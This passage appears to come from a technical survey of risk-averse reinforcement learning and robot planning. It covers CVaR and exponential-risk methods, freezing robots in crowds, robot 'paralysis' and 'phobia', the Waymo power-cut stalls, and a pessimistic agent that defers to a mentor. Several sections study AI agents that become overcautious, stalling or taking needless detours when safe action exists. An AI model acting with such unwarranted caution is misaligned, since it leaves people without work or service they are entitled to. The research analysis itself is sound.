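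Another of their tests separates this failure from correct inaction. An agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. With α = 20%, a single bet is never worthwhile, because the worst 20% of outcomes are exactly the losses. Over six bets, however, an agent that stakes an eighth of its tokens each time has a CVaR of about +1.2 tokens, so betting nothing is not optimal. The standard CVaR gradient still learned to bet nothing and scored about zero, while return capping did better. Someone who saw only the final behaviour could easily conclude that the agent was too risk-averse to bet, although its risk measure favoured betting.

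### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage's method also learns from every episode, through the quantile term described earlier. A successful episode can therefore change the policy even if it falls well outside the worst fraction α.

In the smaller maze, with α = 10% and only 20 episodes per update, the standard gradient had just two episodes to learn from in each update, and it failed again. Of the remedies, return capping reached high returns but did not find the safe path in all ten runs, while the quantile method quickly settled on it. In the spacecraft task, where the random bonus on the right now had a mean of zero, only the quantile method learned to land on the left almost every time.

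The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to return capping. Luo and Delage gave it the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to be a poor choice in mazes. They also removed the PPO-style updates that Mead and colleagues had used, to make all the gradient methods comparable. Nobody has proved that the quantile method's updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage suggest shrinking the weight on the quantile term to zero during training, after which the method has the same guarantees as the ordinary CVaR gradient.

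### Optimism about what the agent does not know

Learners with a safety constraint can get stuck in a similar way. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) changed the Guarded Maze so that danger counts as a separate cost. The short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always has a cost of 4. The agent must maximise its reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost (α = 5%) at or below 5.

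If the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which a risk-neutral agent can accept. But the short path's CVaR is 20, so a risk-averse agent has to take the long path, which is the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Staying away from both paths also satisfies the constraint, and has zero cost.

The table shows how often each agent learned the long path in ten runs of 500,000 steps.

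| Agent | Guard present in 15% of episodes | Guard present in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0% | 0% |
| Risk-averse | 60% | 30% |
| Risk-averse with optimistic exploration | 100% | 80% |

The risk-neutral agent took the short path every time. When the ordinary risk-averse agent failed, it could get stuck without taking either path. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored that path enough to correct the estimate. Similarly, the timid mice described earlier never stayed near the object long enough to learn that it was harmless.

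Their remedy is to keep the agent pessimistic about chance but make it optimistic about what it hasn't yet learned. The guard's presence is truly random, so a cautious agent should remain averse to it. The cost of an unexplored path is uncertain only because the agent lacks data, and it will never get any if it avoids the path.

To measure uncertainty, the program trains several copies of its reward and cost estimates from different starting values. Their estimates are similar for familiar actions but differ more for unfamiliar ones. During exploration, the program raises its reward estimate by a multiple of this difference and lowers each quantile of its cost estimate in the same way. It still averages the worst quantiles, so the result remains a tail measure. The program then shifts each action a limited distance towards whatever looks best under these optimistic estimates, reducing the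 shift to zero by the end of training. If the optimistic cost is below the limit, the program also gives cost less weight relative to reward.

Only the exploration is optimistic. The agent's final policy still comes from the ordinary risk-averse updates, which now use better data.

The maze results are limited because each setting had only ten runs and because McCarthy and colleagues had to add a bonus point in the upper-right corner after agents in early experiments did not explore the long path enough. The gains were also smaller in larger tasks. In a simulated building whose controller had to keep rooms comfortable through power cuts, optimistic exploration improved the average reward from −1,418 to −1,299 while the CVaR of the cost stayed within its limit. In one navigation task at α = 50%, it reduced the CVaR of the cost from 11.9 to 9.6, below the limit of 10, but slightly lowered the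 reward. The method also does not guarantee safety during training, when an optimistic guess about an unfamiliar action may be wrong.

### When pessimism helps exploration

In at least one study, moderate risk aversion made learning easier. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to navigate among obstacles in six tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of tests. Moderately pessimistic training improved exploration. It reduced the penalties for safety violations while raising the total reward, and under a limit on those penalties, the robots collected more reward than risk-neutral ones did.

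The main difference is that the risk aversion is moderate. Markowitz and colleagues rank the episodes in each batch from worst (p = 0) to best (p = 1) and scale each episode's contribution by roughly w′(p), the slope of a weighting function w at the episode's position p. A risk-neutral learner has w′(p) = 1 everywhere. CVaR fits the same scheme, with weight 1/α for the worst fraction α of episodes and zero for the rest. A milder choice would be w′(p) = 2 − 2p, which gives the worst episodes double weight and falls gradually to zero for the best.

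If a fraction f of maze episodes fail and return −32 while the rest return 2, the weighted score is 2 − 34w(f), where w(f) is the weight on the failures. A small reduction in f therefore raises the score in proportion to w′(f).

| Share of episodes that fail | Risk-neutral | Mild pessimism | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 1 | 1.96 | 20 |

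With mild pessimism the learner always has some reason to succeed more often. Once it usually succeeds, it works harder on the remaining failures than a risk-neutral learner would. CVaR concentrates all of this effort at the very end and gives the learner nothing to follow before then. (In the real maze, a mildly pessimistic learner might still settle on the short path. The table only shows that it would not stall.)

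The tasks differ as well. Safety Gym places the goal and obstacles at random in each episode, so a bad episode often means a difficult layout that the robot can learn from. McCarthy and colleagues used the successor to these tasks, which rewards the robot for progress towards the goal, so two failed episodes seldom have exactly the same return. In the Guarded Maze, by contrast, every failure that avoids the guard looks the same, and studying more of them teaches the agent nothing about the long path.

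### How much data caution requires

Even a learner that uses all its episodes needs more data as it becomes more risk-averse. With CVaR, the increase is fairly modest. The standard gradient uses a fraction α of each batch, so at α = 5% the learner must collect about 20 times as many episodes as a risk-neutral learner to use the same number in an update. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which would make up for the lost data, but their sampler can only approximate this.

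Estimating exponential risk can require far more episodes, because a very rare accident can change it substantially. Suppose a task has H steps and costs nothing unless there is an accident, in which case each step costs 1 and the total cost C is H. If the accident has probability exp(−θH), it contributes about 1 to the average of exp(θC), as much as all the other episodes together. The exponential risk is then about (log 2)/θ instead of zero.

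With θ = 0.1 and H = 100, this accident occurs about once in 22,000 episodes. It adds less than 0.005 to the mean cost and about 0.09 to the CVaR at α = 5%, but 6.9 to the exponential risk. After 1,000 episodes, an agent has a 96% chance of never having seen the accident, so it can't tell a policy with a risk of 6.9 from one with no risk. If either θ or H doubles, the accident that matters happens about once in 485 million episodes.

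Regret is the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that for any algorithm whose regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, regret must also grow exponentially with the risk-aversion parameter and the length of the task. Their own algorithms, which explore optimistically, had a worse guarantee, with the square of the task length in the exponent. A 2021 follow-up by Fei and colleagues, *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed the square.

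These are worst-case results, and a task without rare disasters may need much less data. Designers still have reason to check the product θH before training, because a value of θ that an agent can learn with in a task of 20 steps may require too much data in one of 200. Keeping the data requirement manageable means lowering θ as the task gets longer.

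## Why do cautious robots stop when they could move safely?

A robot in a crowd may stop even though it has a safe way forward, because its planner's predictions of where people will walk cover every route. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, and their definition also covers robots that keep moving but make needless manoeuvres to avoid collisions. As with the infeasible constraints described earlier, the planner finds no permitted path, but here the cause is its wrong predictions.

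### How predictions close off every route

Many planners work in two stages. They first predict each pedestrian's path and then look for a path for the robot that avoids all of them. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a common starting point for the first stage, a Kalman filter. It assumes that each person keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from random accelerations. Each new sighting of a person corrects the filter's estimate. Future moments offer no sightings, so the covariance Σ of the prediction keeps growing:

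Σ(t+1) = AΣ(t)Aᵀ + FWFᵀ

The matrix A carries the estimate forward by one step, and the last term adds the effect of the random accelerations.

Suppose three people walk side by side, 3 m apart, towards a robot in a hall 9 m wide. The outer two are each 1.5 m from a wall. The centres of the robot and a person must stay at least 0.5 m apart. The standard deviation σ of each person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.25 m for each second the prediction looks ahead. If the robot must keep the CVaR of its clearance at or above zero, as in the earlier pedestrian example, it must plan to stay 0.5 m + κσ from each person. The middle of a gap is 1.5 m from the people on either side, so the planner can use the gap only while κσ is at most 1 m.

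| α | κ | How far ahead the gaps stay open |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 5.0 s |
| 10% | 1.75 | 2.3 s |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.9 s |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.5 s |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.2 s |

If the robot will meet the group in three seconds, a planner with α at 10% or below finds no way through, even though each gap between the people is three times as wide as the robot needs. The gaps along the walls close even sooner because the robot's body takes up space. If the robot kept going, new sightings would shrink the spread, and one second before the meeting the planner would find a way through at every setting in the table. The robot freezes because the planner evaluates a later moment using only the information available now.

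More risk aversion makes this kind of freezing more likely, but a planner can freeze without using a tail measure. None of the planners in the crowd experiments below used CVaR or an exponential cost.

### Would better predictions help?

If the spread of the predictions causes freezing, the remedy is to reduce the spread. Several groups tried this with more accurate models of how individuals walk. Trautman also describes a more direct method, by Du Toit and Burdick, which holds the covariance of every prediction at the level of the measurement noise. The justification is that the robot will replan as it gets closer, when it will know more. In the example, holding σ at 0.1 m would keep the gaps open at every α in the table.

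Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse enough, but argues that it must fail in a dense one. Even if the planner knows exactly where each person will walk, it has to fit the robot's path into the space they leave free. As more people enter a fixed area, that space runs out and the cost of even the best path grows without limit. Uncertainty only makes this worse, because each person then takes up more of the space. Even at low densities, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around them, however precise the predictions are.

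People can cross dense crowds because they make room for one another. The "perfect" predictions in Trautman's argument leave this out because they are fixed before the robot chooses its path. A model that also predicted how people would respond to each possible path would reveal the openings. The argument shows that a planner in a dense crowd must predict how people will react to the robot, not that accurate prediction is useless.

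It also leaves open how dense a crowd has to be before uncertainty stops being the main problem. Trautman and Krause went further in 2010, writing that individual predictions and their uncertainty have little to do with freezing. That is hard to reconcile with Trautman's concession about sparse crowds, or with the hall example, where uncertainty alone stops the robot.

### Planning for people to make room

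Trautman's remedy, called interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as another member of the crowd. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, and here the program fits it to recordings of people walking. The program starts with a separate distribution for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment:

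1 − a exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and a, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the effect. With a = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 if they are h apart, and 0.99 at 3h. This makes combinations in which people and robot nearly collide very unlikely, while those in which everyone shifts a little remain likely. The program looks for the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, and repeats this with new observations.

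In a simplified case of the model, a robot and a pedestrian are walking straight at each other and need to pass 1 m apart. Each prefers to go straight, and their sideways deviations are Gaussian, with variance v for the robot and v′ for the pedestrian. In the most probable way to pass, the robot moves aside v/(v + v′) metres and the pedestrian moves the rest. If the variances are equal, each moves half a metre. A conventional planner in effect sets v′ to zero, so the robot has to make the whole detour.

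Trautman rejects the assumption that people always give way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. The joint model starts with an expectation of cooperation, but if someone keeps walking straight ahead, the observations gradually outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around them.

### Testing the two explanations

Trautman first tested the method on more than eight minutes of video recorded above a university doorway in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, the cooperative planner and a noncooperative one received the same start and destination as a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The noncooperative planner used only the most probable path for each person and ignored any uncertainty around it. Trautman considers it very similar to Du Toit's planner, so the test roughly compares the two explanations.

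| | Average path length | Average closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 378 pixels | 21 pixels |
| Cooperative planner | 370 pixels | 23 pixels |
| Noncooperative planner | 403 pixels | 28 pixels |

The noncooperative planner usually went around the outside of the crowd, which made its path about 7% longer than the pedestrian's. It kept a larger distance from people on average, but in two of the ten scenes it came within 8 and 11 pixels of someone, less than the width of a person's shoulders in the video (about 13 pixels). Its extra caution did not always make it safer. The people in the recording could not react to a robot. They had made room for the pedestrian, so the test shows that the cooperative planner anticipates such openings, but not that people would make room for a robot.

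To find out, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) sent a robot across a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). It had to travel 6 m through a 20 m² area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Signs at the doors warned customers, but nobody told them how to behave. People in crowds had hardly noticed an earlier, smaller version, so the researchers gave this one a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

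Over about three months they collected 488 runs. An operator stayed nearby and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. Runs stopped this way counted as unsafe. One of the cooperative planners assumed each person had a single known destination, while the other allowed for several possible ones.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, at equal crowd densities |
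|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

In the raw figures, the robot was more than three times as safe with cooperation, but a larger share of the noncooperative runs took place in dense crowds, where every planner did worse. The last column corrects for this by weighting each planner's results to match the crowd densities in the noncooperative runs. With this correction, the better cooperative planner has about half as many unsafe runs as the noncooperative one, which is still a large improvement. The correction is rough because some densities had only a handful of runs.

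The noncooperative robot rarely found a path through the middle of the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. Trautman and colleagues regard the wall-hugging as a form of freezing, which fits the definition's mention of needless manoeuvres. The cooperative robot drove into the crowd, and people made room for it.

The noncooperative planner with the more detailed model of where people were going did worse than the cooperative planner with the simpler model. This supports the view that cooperation matters more than precise individual predictions. Individual predictions may still matter somewhat, since the cooperative planner did better when it allowed for several destinations, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

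The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the dispute. Its noncooperative planner was a stand-in built by critics of that approach. Trautman was also the operator who decided when to stop a run, and he presumably knew which planner was controlling the robot.

In the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre, even the better cooperative planner was unsafe in all five runs. Trautman and colleagues say it performed comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre, but they were comparing travel times. The human drivers, who steered the robot by remote control, had no unsafe runs in 85.

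### A robot that only waits

A fourth planner in the cafeteria, which could only drive straight towards the goal and choose its speed, literally froze. Ten times a second, it predicted where the crowd would be half a second later, rejected every speed with too high a probability of collision, and chose the fastest of the safest remaining speeds. It was always safe, but once the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, or 11 people in the test area, the robot stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

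Waiting did not help people cooperate, because bystanders could not tell whether a motionless robot was switched off or waiting for them. When the cooperative planner had to stop, it kept turning the robot on the spot to look for a way through, which at least showed that the robot was trying to move. But one customer noticed the turning and kept stepping in front of the robot, in what the researchers called the "robot dance".

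A cautious robot's performance can fall before it stops completely. Citing the cafeteria experiments, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) write in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that performance (they do not say how it was measured) fell about threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while the robot froze only at 0.55. In the cafeteria, 0.2 is just four people. A designer who looks for a problem only after the robot stops will therefore miss most of the decline. The robot in these experiments could not steer around anyone, so 0.55 is not a general threshold for freezing.

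Sun and colleagues propose a broader cause, which is that robots misjudge how willing people are to make room. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. A robot that ignores its own effect on the pedestrian predicts that there will be no room to pass and plans an unnecessary detour.

A cooperative planner can also get this wrong if it assumes that people are as flexible at the door as in an open room. In the example, the robot predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and dash through the door, so it plans an equally aggressive dash. This is like using the wrong value of v′ in the simplified passing problem above. Sun and colleagues instead let the planner revise both parties' flexibility at every step, and their simulated robot and pedestrian pass through the door together. They call the case study anecdotal, and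 it does not test whether real pedestrians behave as the model predicts.

### Learning to move through a crowd

A robot can also learn to cooperate without an explicit model of people's reactions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy converts laser readings, the robot's speed and the direction of the goal directly into a speed and heading, so no separate prediction stage can rule out every route. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones in simulated and real environments.

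They also point out that a dense crowd can hide the walls and corners a robot uses to work out where it is, which makes freezing worse. To find its position again, the robot has to move to a place with clearer landmarks, which it can't do while frozen. Their robot chooses among such places partly by using the learned policy to estimate how easily it can reach each one through the people nearby.

Needless detours are harder to notice than complete stops, so researchers have started to measure them. In *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026) test robots that must interpret orders such as "move carefully" in simulated supermarkets, restaurants and hospitals. Their over-conservatism score is the share of problems in which the robot takes a detour when it should take the direct route.

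One planner uses a language model to judge whether each hazard is worth a detour and which of two hazards the robot should avoid more. It compares hazards because scoring each one separately tends to produce cautious scores that differ little from each other. The planner turns the model's answers into a ranking instead of a list of forbidden areas, so it returns a route whenever the map has one, even if every route crosses a hazard. It made far fewer needless detours than other planners based on language models.

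### Paralysis and phobia

Robots can also get stuck with no people around. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, catalogues 14 "neuroses" in robots that move around a grid. In one of them, paralysis, the robot keeps planning but doesn't move for a long time, even though safe steps are available. This can happen when two routes are almost equally good and setting off carries a small penalty.

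Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 0.3 to setting off and 0.1 to waiting one more planning cycle. If it compares only these two numbers, it will wait in every cycle. After four cycles, the total penalty for waiting is 0.4, which is more than the penalty for leaving at the start. Unlike the correct inaction described earlier, waiting is best in each comparison but not over the whole task. This can happen without risk aversion, although Howard lists overly conservative collision margins among the possible causes.

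Howard's detector for paralysis looks for four signs over a recent stretch of time: many planning cycles without any movement, no expected progress, no new observations, and a cost of waiting that stays close to or below the cost of the best step. The proposed repairs force a decision:

- After a set number of idle cycles, the robot takes the best safe step and commits to the next few.
- The robot may stay idle only if moving is worse by a clear margin.
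- A charge for idling grows for as long as the robot stands still.

In the example, a penalty that grows by 0.05 per cycle would make the robot leave in the sixth cycle. A new observation or a breach of the safety limit can override the commitment.

A related entry, exploration paralysis, describes a robot that stays in the part of the map it knows because its planner penalises uncertainty too heavily. The robot resembles the learners in the previous section that never tried the long path. Howard suggests rewarding the robot for gaining information and lowering the uncertainty penalty in areas that have proved safe.

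Howard has not tested the detectors and repairs for paralysis. The paper's only experiment concerns what Howard calls phobic avoidance. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid looks for food, some of which is poisonous. After eating poisonous food, it attaches a penalty to the cells involved and later takes longer routes to avoid them, even though it can see the whole grid.

In one example, the agent walks five steps to one food cell instead of four to another. Penalties add 2.8 to the longer route, for a total of 7.8. At the same rate, they would add 4.0 to the shorter route, for a total of 8.0, so the longer route has the lower total. In a second example, the agent takes 12 steps instead of 10 to reach the same food. The same calculation gives 20.2 for the longer route and 19.4 for the shorter one, so a single penalty rate does not explain the choice.

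Howard detects phobia by comparing two judgements of the same situation, one that includes the remembered penalties and one based on the shortest route overall. If the two keep giving different first steps, the remembered penalties are probably causing the behaviour. Another measure is the length of the detour compared with the lowest-risk route. To repair a phobia, a designer could limit the length of detours or make the agent retest places it avoids.

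Fixing one symptom at a time may leave deeper problems, so Howard also proposes "destructive testing". A program would evolve maps and disturbances that make the robot delay, dither or waste as much energy as possible, and developers would then retrain the robot on the worst cases. The retraining would penalise the robot for standing still when it could move safely. Howard suggests optionally adding CVaR to concentrate on the worst of these cases. CVaR should make the robot less passive here, because the worst outcomes would be the ones in which it fails to act.

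### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the cause a few days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its service.

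The cars therefore had a rule for crossing, unlike a frozen robot whose planner finds no path. The weak point was the remote workers, whom the whole fleet shared. If they can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 60 cars will be waiting after half an hour, even if each request is reasonable. A safeguard like this can work well for years and then fail when the same unusual event affects the whole fleet. Waymo did not mention CVaR, exponential costs or any other risk measure in its explanation. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

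## How can a designer keep caution without losing the ability to act?

A designer has to decide how averse to risk an agent should be, and what it should do when no option is acceptable. Waymo's power-cut problem shows that the designer still has to make the second decision even when the agent has someone to ask.

### Why θ does not carry over to a new task

A designer who rescales the costs has to rescale θ too, as in the first delivery example, because its units are one over cost. The right value of θ also depends on the noise. Suppose a task's total cost is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Both risk measures then add a premium to the mean cost:

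exponential risk = mean + θs²/2

CVaR = mean + κs

Here κ is 2.06 at α = 5%, as before. If the noise doubles, the CVaR premium doubles and the exponential premium quadruples.

The length of the task matters too. If each of n steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of s = √n.

| Steps | Premium per step, α = 5% | Premium per step, θ = 0.5 | θ with the same premium as α = 5% |
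|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.25 | 4.13 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

As a task gets longer, the premium per step stays the same if θ is fixed but shrinks if α is fixed, as in the earlier runs of bets. To keep θ matched to α = 5%, a designer has to divide θ by ten whenever the task becomes 100 times as long. The product θs has no units, so it transfers between tasks better than θ does.

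The fraction α needs no such conversion, but choosing it still takes judgement, because how often the worst cases occur depends on the length of a run. The worst 5% of ten-minute deliveries may occur several times a day, while the worst 5% of year-long runs occur about once in 20 years.

Published values of θ must also be converted, because sources define the parameter differently. *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* (Chapman and Smith, 2021) uses negative values for risk aversion. The parameter in QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* is the reciprocal of the θ used here, so a larger number means less caution. In QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, the parameter is −2θ. A designer who copies a value without checking its convention could build a controller that seeks risk.

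In LEQG problems, neurotic breakdown puts an upper limit on θ, and constraining predictive variance instead avoids this limit. Neither the limit nor the constraint determines how much caution is right.

### Choosing θ by what the data can rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent treat risk sensitivity as distrust of a model. Each value of θ has a worst model, the one an imaginary opponent would choose against the agent. If the available data are clearly inconsistent with that model, the agent is guarding against something the designer can already rule out. The caution is easier to defend if the data fit the worst model almost as well as the trusted one.

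Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, turn this idea into a procedure. For a given θ, the designer computes the worst model and considers a test that picks whichever of the trusted and worst models makes the data more likely, given as much data as really exists. The detection-error probability, p, is the average of the test's error rates when the trusted model generated the data and when the worst model did. It is 50% at θ = 0, where the models are identical, and falls as θ grows. The designer chooses a reasonable p and finds the θ that produces it, by simulation if there is no formula.

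Under the trusted model, the delivery robot's shortcut has a 5% chance of an accident with a penalty of 100, while the detour has a certain penalty of 10.

| θ | Preferred option | Chance of an accident in the worst model | p with 20 crossings | p with 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | shortcut | 12.5% | 27% | 9% |
| 0.0137 | tie | 17% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.05 | detour | 89% | below 0.0001% | practically 0 |

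In the middle row, the statistician with 20 crossings picks the worst model if there are two or more accidents. This happens 26% of the time under the trusted model, and there are fewer than two accidents 12% of the time under the worst model. The average of these two error rates is 19%.

A robot with θ = 0.05 acts as if nearly nine in ten crossings end in an accident. Observing twenty crossings would almost certainly show that this rate is wrong, so distrust of the model cannot justify a θ this high.

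Suppose the designer chooses p = 10%. With 20 recorded crossings, θ is about 0.0175 and the robot takes the detour. With 100, θ is about 0.0095 and it takes the shortcut. More evidence thus makes the robot less cautious without anyone retuning θ by feel. The decision also doesn't depend on the units, because expressing the costs in cents instead of dollars divides the calibrated θ by 100.

### The same method with Gaussian shocks

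QuantEcon applies the method to US consumption, using 235 quarters of data. Each quarter brings a standard Gaussian shock, and the worst model shifts the mean of every shock by w. After T quarters, the log of the likelihood ratio between the models has a standard deviation of |w|√T, and its mean lies w²T/2 from zero on the correct side. It therefore points to the wrong model with probability

p = Φ(−|w|√T/2)

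where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For p = 10%, |w| has to be 0.167. This lowers quarterly consumption growth from 0.495% to 0.411%. A statistician with 59 years of data would still choose wrongly one time in ten, yet after 60 years the difference would leave consumption about 18% lower than the trusted model predicts.

The lecture compares a model of consumption in which every shock has a permanent effect with one in which consumption drifts back to a trend. A shock does less lasting harm in the second model, so the same θ produces a smaller shift. At θ = 0.167, p is 10% in the first model and 40% in the second. Lowering p to 10% in the second model requires raising θ to 0.83.

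The method settled a puzzle about an earlier study by Thomas Tallarini, who needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 in the first model and 75 in the second to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. Critics replied that nobody shows such extreme aversion when buying insurance or lottery tickets. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reinterpret the coefficient as a measure of doubt about the model and calibrate it by detection instead of by experiments with gambles. With p held fixed, the two models give nearly identical asset prices.

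### What the calibration leaves open

Someone still has to choose p, and a doubt that is hard to refute can justify a lot of caution. In the first consumption model, a consumer who trusts the model would give up about 0.25% of consumption to remove all fluctuations. A consumer who doubts the model, with θ set so that p = 10%, would give up about 8%, almost all of it to remove the doubt. A designer should therefore check how a calibrated agent behaves before relying on p.

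A large dataset can also mislead. A robot that has crossed a road 10,000 times in summer would have a θ close to zero on the first icy morning, because the test assumes the old data still describes the road. The method also leaves out model complexity. Hansen and colleagues compare a consumer who sees every component of income with one who has to infer the components from the total. At equal p, having to infer them adds little to the price of uncertainty. The researchers suspect this is because p does not properly penalise the second consumer's more complex model.

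Watching a careful person would not be a reliable way to find θ either, because distrust of a model can have the same effect on behaviour as patience. In QuantEcon's numerical reproduction of a result about saving, a consumer who distrusts the model and has a discount factor of 0.9971 saves exactly as a more patient consumer who trusts it, with a discount factor of 0.9995, would. Asset prices can separate the two explanations in an economy, but a robot's operator produces no comparable data.

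The calibration accounts only for uncertainty about the model. If losing a robot would harm the firm by more than the robot's price, perhaps because the firm would have to suspend its service, the designer should include the extra harm in the cost function.

### Exponential utility or CVaR?

Smith and Chapman formulate the two criteria as parallel control problems. In both, the goal is to find one policy that is best from every starting state. Both have a finite optimum if the total cost has a lower bound and meets a further condition, which differs between the criteria. The main difference is that CVaR requires extra computation to keep track of the past.

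The designer faces a trade-off because α is easier to choose but θ is easier to compute with. CVaR suits a designer who can say what fraction of runs matters and has time to compute the policy in advance. Exponential utility suits a controller that must replan quickly, provided someone has checked θ against the noise, the horizon and the data.

A designer can choose θ by computing the exponential policy for a range of values, simulating each policy, and keeping the one whose costs have the lowest CVaR at the chosen α. This search takes little computation but may miss the best CVaR policy, which can depend on past costs, as in the two-stage delivery example.

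### An agent that asks a mentor

However well the designer chooses θ or α, the agent will sometimes face a situation where every option looks unacceptable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes that the agent then hand the decision to a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent is an idealised reinforcement learner with a large set of world-models. Each model gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent starts with a prior weight on every model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then selects models from most to least probable until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any selected model, and it follows the policy for which this value is highest. A higher β includes more models,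 which makes the agent more pessimistic.

The agent is pessimistic only about what it does not know. Within each model, it averages over chance outcomes, as a risk-neutral agent does. This is the reverse of McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic exploration in the maze.

Suppose a delivery robot has four world models and can try a new bridge, take its usual detour, or wait. Rewards range from 0 (disaster) to 1.

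| World-model | Weight | Bridge | Detour | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is fast | 60% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridge is fairly fast | 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridge collapses | 8% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Everything fails | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 85%, the robot uses only the first two models. The bridge is worth at least 0.7 under both, so the robot crosses it. At β = 95%, the robot also uses the third model, which lowers the bridge's worst case to 0, so it takes the detour. At β = 99%, it uses all four models. Every action then has a worst case of 0, so the robot has to ask the mentor.

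The agent also defers to the mentor at other times, because a pessimistic agent acting alone would never try anything new. At every step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2 and the mentor appears to have an advantage of 0.4, the agent defers 20% of the time.

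### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, such as driving onto a railway line. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

the agent never causes the event for the first time in its whole life. If the event ever does happen, a mentor's action brings it about. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The number c compares it with a "doom" model, which matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

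Until the event happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weight. If β is high enough, the doom model always stays in the agent's set. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or defers. The designer doesn't need to describe the event or even think of it.

The theorem requires the agent's set of models to include both the true model and the doom model. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the doom model is included by using every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, so the theorem covers events that a program can recognise within similar limits.

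The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.99995%. A long period under the mentor's control could raise w, the weight of the true model, to, say, 90%, and β could then fall to about 99.996%. Further learning would hardly help, because c stays fixed.

The theorem also does not distinguish harmful events from useful ones. The first crossing of a new bridge is unprecedented whether or not the bridge is safe. Once the mentor has crossed, there is a precedent, and the agent may follow. A related result shows that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions within the same limits.

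The agent can still do more than copy the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of its own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin, however small. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. The proof assumes that the agent's candidates include the true world-model and the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

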